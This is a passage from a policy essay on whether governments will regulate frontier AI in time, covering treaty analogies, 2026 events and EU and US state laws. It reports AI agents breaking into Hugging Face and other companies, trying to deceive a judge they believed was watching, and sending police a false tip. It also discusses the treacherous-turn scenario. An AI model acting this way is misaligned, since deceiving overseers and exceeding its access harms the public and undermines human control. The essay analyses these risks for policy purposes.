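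Inspectors can do this work because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors might be able to track chips in the same way. But attempts to control chips in 2026 were discouraging. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to another department. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November. And a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied.

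The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when governments agree quickly but nobody checks compliance. It opened for signature in April 1972, less than three years after President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and no disaster had prompted it. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The United States rejected a draft inspection scheme in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

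AI resembles biology more than ozone in this respect, because the same data centre can serve chatbots or train a forbidden model, just as the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. Many governments could therefore quickly sign an agreement on AI, and it could still fail for twenty years without most of them knowing.

The four cases are evidence that governments sometimes control dangerous technologies, but weaker evidence that they do so because the danger is great. Nuclear weapons were the most frightening of the four technologies, yet governments took the longest to agree on a treaty for them. Governments made the most progress where the harm was visible, the remedy was affordable and cheating could be detected.

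### Too early to know, too late to change

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, explains why governments so often miss the right moment to act. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories and jobs around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

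Financially, AI is already well into the second stage. In November 2026, Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. He returned within two weeks, after President Trump lobbied the board. An order to stop training frontier models would presumably cost investors more. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market and has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

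Customers also become attached to the AI products they already use. Scribner (2026) observes in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that agents are more valuable when they can access people's emails and the internet, so users want companies to loosen restrictions just as the models become more capable.

The dilemma is a tendency that governments can overcome. They got rid of CFCs, even though these were deeply entrenched. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies they can later correct. But he assumed that knowledge of a technology improves with time, and for AI it may not. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers, told Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Correcting a technology late is ordinarily expensive, but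 correcting a superintelligence that could resist might be impossible.

Politics also moves more slowly than AI, which Scribner gives as one reason the United States has no compulsory national framework. This argument is weaker than it looks because lawmakers don't have to anticipate every model. They can give an official the power to halt, within days, any model that turns out to be dangerous. But lawmakers still have to pass the law that creates this power, and the official must be willing to use it and able to tell which models are dangerous.

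### Will there be a warning first?

If governments act only after a disaster, they have to survive that disaster. They always survive an aircraft crash, but the first AI disaster clear enough to convince everybody might leave them unable to respond.

Even if an accident would make governments act, a slow response could leave a large risk of catastrophe. As a rough calculation with invented probabilities, suppose that each year brings a 30% chance of such an accident and a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, and that the two never happen in the same year. The accident then comes first six times in seven, so even a perfect and immediate response would leave a 14% chance of catastrophe. If effective law follows two years after the accident, about as long as Congress took after the Grand Canyon collision, the chance that the catastrophe comes before the law is about 23%. If it takes 13 years,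 the time between the first warning about ozone and the Montreal Protocol, the chance is about 56%. The real yearly risk would probably rise as models improved, which would make a delay more dangerous.

Governments might get a warning before a catastrophe, because weaker systems come before stronger ones and are clumsier. A model with bad tendencies would probably be caught doing something crude before any successor could do something fatal. In the summer of 2026, for example, the agents at OpenAI left more than a thousand transcripts of their misconduct. But a misaligned model might behave well until it can win, which is known as a treacherous turn. Investigators would then have to deal with a system that hides its faults, which aircraft never do.

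A warning also works only if people agree about what it means. Writers in the Breakthrough Journal read the Hugging Face breach as a reason for calm because it happened in a test. Several explanations fit the breach, so each side can keep its existing view. The ozone hole was easier to interpret because Molina and Rowland had already explained how CFCs would destroy ozone, although scientists needed further measurements over Antarctica to confirm that CFCs were the cause.

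### Everyone expects someone else to solve it

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more concrete reason for doubt in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on their book's website. They report that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They are especially harsh about Pichai, who expects humanity to rally against the dangers of a technology his own company is building. They think politicians who talk of winning the race to advanced AI make the opposite mistake, since nobody can win it unless engineers solve the technical problem first.

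If they are right, warnings can lead to less action than one would expect. An official who hears that AI is dangerous but assumes engineers are dealing with it has no reason to hurry, and neither does an engineer who assumes officials are. Their evidence is anecdotal and from 2025. An adviser had told them that Congress generally did not believe the companies' claims to be trying to build superintelligence.

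Few politicians could now claim that nobody had told them about superintelligence. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so its use of the term is little evidence of what it believes. But in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence in the proper sense (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has said that Huang's conduct shows why he cannot be trusted to regulate himself.

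Companies and governments still pass the problem to each other. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability, according to Scribner. Two months later, the White House responded with an accord under which the companies would mostly supervise themselves.

### From the breach to the accord

The most forceful American action of 2026 came before the Hugging Face breach. Scribner reports that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and that Mythos returned in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. The White House had also set up a voluntary arrangement that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, which intelligence agencies screen, according to TVW. The government could therefore already stop a model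 when it wanted to, and it did so without waiting for people to die.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. If warnings lead governments to act, we should see evidence of it in the months that followed.

The first international response came on 25 September, after 71 days. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which is voluntary and focuses on safety assessments by internal and external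 auditors.

On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation may not have been a response to the breach, because it may have begun before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the breach. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to the summer, and *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites a report that it had been under way for months. In mid-October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. The demands are legally binding, but the commission is looking for harm to consumers and has not said that it has found any violation.

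By then there had been further incidents. OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites but had not accessed private accounts. In October, Anthropic's models also tried to reach government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection laws. With so many events close together, it is hard to say which caused which response. Anthropic researchers had also publicly warned on 8 September that AI might kill everyone, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Such warnings may have done more than the breach to bring about the accord.

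### An election, a summit and some deadlines

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). On 3 November, voters gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's analysis, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, the question did not separate AI from data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, but they may have been worried about electricity prices rather than extinction. More direct evidence comes from a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which found that eight in ten American adults think it extremely or very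 important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Later in November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on what to do. By early December, three serious bills on frontier models were in circulation, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its backers. It would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The median time between changes in which model is most capable has recently been seven weeks, and at that rate there would be about 11 changes before those measures start. Common Dreams reports that Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year".

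The election result does not settle whether any bill becomes law. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, so four Republicans would have to help. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to support it. The Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain, even among people who want one.

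Diplomacy went a little further. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency for Xi's remark that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at length about the incident channel on 10 November but did not say whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In the same speech, he said he expected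 the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). If that happens, it could matter more than the pledge, because engineers on both sides would be discussing something they can measure.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, 140 days after the disclosure. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a committee of independent board members meet to review their compliance. Each company would hire its own auditor under this plan, and the history of the 737 MAX is a reason to be wary of that arrangement.

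### How each side can read the year

Someone who trusts governments to act can point out that all this happened after a breach that killed nobody. Congress took 26 months to respond to 128 deaths over the Grand Canyon, and governments took 28 months to respond to the ozone hole with a treaty. Five months after the breach, the two most powerful countries were discussing AI incidents at the highest level, and members of Congress had drafted bills that few people would have taken seriously a year earlier. Purser told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been in 2025. Pichai's mechanism seems to be working, since public alarm has grown with the evidence and politicians have responded to that alarm.

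A pessimist can reply that governments had unusually good warnings and still set no new binding limit on frontier models. The people building the technology said publicly that it might kill everyone, their models broke into real companies, and most of the public wanted AI controlled. The law passed 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision was binding, whereas the dates in the accord are promises. Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown throughout.

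The Nvidia scandal strengthens the pessimist's case. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang to be a Chinese agent. Within 18 days, the Commerce Department had issued its rule on rented chips, and within 25 it had put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. Washington can evidently impose binding rules in under a month, but in this case the threat was a foreign rival, the department already had the power to act, and the rules protected America's lead in AI instead of slowing it down.

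The record supports the regulation objection more than Yudkowsky and Soares expected in 2025, when they saw nothing close to a serious response, but less than Pichai's version requires. His argument depends on people acting in proportion to the danger, and so far how much their governments have done has mostly depended on how easily the response fitted what they already wanted to do. A worse accident might change that, but relying on one means hoping it is severe enough to frighten a reluctant president into acting and limited enough that regulation is still possible afterwards.

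## Would the laws in force prevent a catastrophe?

Congress has passed no law that limits frontier models, and the White House accord is voluntary. The rules that bind developers come from the European Union and three American states.

### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act requires all companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so about 2,900 of them would reach that threshold in 100 days. The developer of such a model must test it, partly by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the serious risks it finds, guard the model against theft and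 report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than that amount, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

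SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Lawmakers have therefore already written loss of control into law. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

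New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the developer's owners and the people officials can contact. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect these statements and can add reporting requirements without a new law.

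Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
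| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforced by | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; new state office | Attorney General; emergency management agency |
| Largest main fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

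California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, but it places no obligations on developers. A state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent organisations that assess AI risks. Nobody has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his bill a voluntary framework. A developer might still want an audit because a court can consider it as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

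### Training and internal use

A misaligned model could do harm while its developer was still testing it, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only once a model reaches the market, and the Act exempts research and development before then. A company that plans a release must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass the threshold, so officials may hear about a model before it is finished. But most of the duties would probably not apply to a model that a company kept for its own researchers.

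The state laws go further. SB 53 applies from the start of training, and it requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. New York and Illinois require the disclosure statement before a large developer may develop a frontier model in the state. But none of the three laws limits what a company may train or requires anyone to approve its plans.

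### Stopping a system before it does harm

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it has strong evidence of a serious risk. But it does not approve models before release, so it has to discover the danger before it can act. Withdrawing a model from European customers also would not stop it from running in an American data centre.

No official has a comparable power under the state laws. New York makes it illegal to operate without a disclosure statement, but the Act contains no safety test that the office could use to refuse one, so a developer can operate if it gives accurate information and pays its share of the office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers.

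The power that the Commerce Department used against two of Anthropic's models in June does not come from any of these laws, and whether anyone uses it again depends on the administration.

### Checking what developers report

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts it appoints. California relies mainly on developers and their employees to be honest. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report a serious danger, but it gives the state no right to examine a model.

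Illinois will rely on auditors. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed Act, forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

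The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework. This is a serious weakness because it makes vague promises legally safer than precise ones, though publishing them may embarrass the company. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop training when a model shows a particular dangerous ability, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures." All three states also let developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

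An auditor who finds perfect compliance may also know little about whether the model is safe. For example, Anthropic sincerely misjudged why its own models had broken into real companies, so even an honest report would have repeated the mistake.

### Developers abroad

Foreign companies must follow the EU's rules if they place a model on the European market. The American laws may reach almost as far. Under the interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any developer whose models users in one of the three states can access, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

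Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in America would be much harder. A foreign developer could also avoid the laws by keeping its model in its own country. The New York Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a secret project elsewhere. A superintelligence built by such a project could still threaten New Yorkers, even if none of them had used it.

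### What a fine can do

For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 13 minutes' revenue.

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if doing so saves more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose skipping a safety test saves $300 million and the fine is $1.2 billion. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected fine is $240 million, so the company skips the test. At 30%, the expected fine rises to $360 million, and the company is better off running the test.

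This reasoning fails if the harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the fine, even if it were 100% of turnover. The prospect of their own deaths should frighten the company's owners more than any fine, but it does not deter people who think the chance is tiny or who expect a rival to take the same risk anyway.

Fines can still deter carelessness that officials could discover before a disaster. A developer violates these laws by failing to publish its framework or report an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The EU's fines are large enough to deter this, but the states' fines are so small that a developer has more to fear from the publicity.

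### What a report can do

The state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the July breach. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did try to deceive a judge they believed was watching. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

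A reporting deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI announced its models' role two days after noticing the attack. It would not have helped with Anthropic's January break-in either, because the deadline is counted from when a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic did not discover that one until August. A duty to search records for misconduct might have revealed it sooner.

Reports are more useful when one office receives them from every company. Suppose a new kind of deception has a 20% chance of appearing at any one company in a given year. An office that hears from five companies has a 67% chance of learning about it that year (1 − 0.8⁵). It could then warn the other four, or tell legislators that the fault keeps recurring. This is one way around the Collingridge dilemma, because officials learn about a danger while it is still easy to correct.

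Most people would learn much less, because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. Officials will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. They can share individual reports with other parts of government, so the system's value depends heavily on whether someone with the power to act reads them.

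### Washington against the states

Even these modest laws may not last. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But in December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

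In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a Republican's bill that resembled California's law. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

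Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an administration can get state laws changed without winning in court. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any judge ruled on the lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Butler's group says the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

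Congress can override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would also bar states from placing new obligations on developers in these areas, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues report that her version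 would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

The technology industry reasonably complains about having to follow different rules in different states. Its trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. However, this estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025 alone, rather than just the laws on frontier developers, which apply to only a handful of companies.

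Overriding state laws need not make a catastrophe more likely if states get something better in exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would replace state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, which no state official can do now. That power would do more to prevent a catastrophe than published frameworks would.

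### Licences and limits on training

The obvious next step is to require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. From January 2027, New York's new office will keep a public list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. To turn this list into a licensing system, the state would have to define the grounds for refusing an application and give the office the power to refuse one.

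Deciding on what grounds to refuse a licence is difficult. An aircraft regulator knows what makes a wing fail, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model much more capable than today's is safe. An honest licensing office might have to refuse every application above some level of capability, which would amount to a ban on those models.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. From the start, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so the agreement would forbid a run of that size. MIRI wants people to keep access to safe applications that already exist.

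Inspectors can apply a limit on computing power before anyone knows what a model can do, which gives it a great advantage over a safety test. Under MIRI's draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily break the limit.

### Keeping track of the chips

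The agreement depends on keeping track of chips because a forbidden training run could be physically small. At the rate given earlier, 290 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. With cooling, they would use about 0.4 megawatts, too little for a satellite to tell their building from an ordinary industrial one.

Governments can already count chips when they are sold. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Tracking where chips go after a sale is harder. Since the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia has started requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are.

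Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing. They could measure how much data passes between chips, since large training runs need fast, constant communication. They could also repeat a random sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. Neither method would find a cluster the inspectors didn't know about, so MIRI also counts on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, as nuclear inspectors have had to.

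Such an agreement would require the United States and China to let rivals into some of their most sensitive buildings. They have not yet said publicly what counts as an AI incident, and MIRI itself concedes that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

### How better training methods weaken the limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train today. A limit of 10²⁴ is a thousand times lower, or about ten halvings, so at that rate the system could be trained under the limit in less than seven years. It could be trained under a limit of 10²⁶ in about 27 months.

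This problem already affects the laws in force. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the thresholds in Europe and California, yet the model matched GPT-4o on many tests. The European Commission can still designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but legislators would have to change the law.

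An international authority could keep lowering its limit, but it would soon have to monitor very small projects. Three H100s can perform slightly more than 10²² operations in 100 days, and many university laboratories have more than three. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. This would probably delay progress, since some of it depends on large experiments that the agreement would stop. But inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as hardware, and researchers can work out ideas on a whiteboard.

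### What critics fear from strong rules

LeCun fears that strict rules would put AI under the control of a few companies. In 2023, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking rules that would serve their own interests. If only a company with hundreds of lawyers could obtain a licence, developers of open-weight models might disappear, and most people would depend on two or three firms for much of what they read.

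The state laws mostly avoid this, because a company with revenue below $500 million has to do little more than publish a basic description of its model and report serious incidents. MIRI's limit would apply as strictly to Google as to a start-up, but it could leave today's leading companies with models that nobody else was allowed to build.

Large firms can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York scaled back its bill after pressure from the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final changes cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A licensing office would probably face both kinds of pressure, with large companies asking for requirements their rivals couldn't afford and then for leniency for themselves.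 Independent funding for auditors would help, since even in Illinois an auditor needs the developer's goodwill to be rehired the next year.

Strong rules could also lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. Suppose that more advanced AI would save a million people a year through better medicine, and that a ban delays it by ten years. Ten million people would then die who could have been saved. With eight billion people alive, the ban would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, even if we ignore future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% will find that easy to believe, but someone who thinks it is one in a million should oppose the ban, because even removing the whole risk would not lower it by that much. The calculation also assumes that the ban works. A ban that only moved the research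 somewhere secret would lose the benefits and keep the danger.

Finally, governments could abuse the power to inspect every large data centre and halt any model. They could punish a company for its politics or suppress a model whose answers they disliked. Clear legal grounds and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, and voters can replace officials, so Sparrow's objection to an all-powerful protector is weaker when applied to governments.

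Governments might also exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI solely for military or national security purposes. SB 53 leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and the New York and Illinois laws define a developer as a nongovernmental person or group. A stronger law with the same exemptions could stop companies from building superintelligence without stopping an army from building it in secret.

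MIRI's agreement would apply to governments too, but somebody would have to enforce it against a country that refused. Yudkowsky has written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the strike could start a nuclear war.

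## How much safety do the three objections add up to?

A sceptic can concede that none of the three objections is certain to hold, since AI systems might develop dangerous goals, a friendly AI might come too late and governments might fail to act, and still argue that a catastrophe requires all three failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which don't work every time but together can prevent many infections. Engineers call this layering of imperfect protections defence in depth, and often picture it as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

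### Four ways to survive

Most arguments about AI risk describe how AI would destroy humanity, which makes them easy to dismiss as speculation. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), instead describes four main ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody builds an extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. In oversight, some systems have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

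The regulation objection depends on a cultural plateau, and the motive objection depends on alignment. Under Cappelen and colleagues' low standard for alignment, an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics would pass if it had no reason to compete with us. The friendly-AI objection doesn't quite match oversight, because it relies on machines rather than people to stop the dangerous systems. None of the three objections involves a technical plateau, so a sceptic who expects one has another reason to expect safety.

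To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely a technical plateau is to fail, then how likely a ban is to fail if there is no technical plateau, and so on down the list. They multiply the four answers. It is like tossing up to four biased coins in turn, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They work out the result for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
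|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each protection is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four protections, their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

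Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80% likely must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working to bring the risk down to 5% (0.2 × 0.25). Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment. LeCun would probably make it readily, so the calculation shows what he has to defend but doesn't prove him wrong.

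The estimate also depends on how its terms are defined. It covers the next few thousand years, so a ban that lasted a century would not count as a success. However, it leaves out futures in which AI systems govern us but allow us much freedom in our private lives. A permanent loss of political control could be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, and including it would raise the estimate.

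In a commentary on the paper, Dung objects that the method overestimates the risk if it misses a way to survive, such as many superhuman AIs that each want power but stop one another from taking it. He therefore treats the result as an upper bound. The traditional method, which adds up the probabilities of the ways AI could destroy us, gives a lower bound because it may miss some of them. If the known routes to destruction add up to 3%, and there is a 20% chance that none of the known routes to survival works, the risk is between 3% and 20%. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

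Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth way to survive, in which many AIs exist and aligned ones restrain the others. But they doubt that they have missed much. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, the real one will seldom surprise you. The comparison is a little generous, because we have no experience of living with a superintelligence to draw on when listing the possibilities. The fifth way also affects their conclusion. If it had a 30% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 4.4%, below their 5%.

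### Multiplying the three objections

The same method works for the three objections alone. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose that any one protection is enough to prevent a catastrophe, that the three are independent, and that the chance of failure is 0.4 for harmless motives and 0.7 each for a timely friendly AI and regulation. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196. The sceptic's argument is strongest in this case, because the three together prevent a catastrophe about four times in five even though two of them are each more likely to fail than work.

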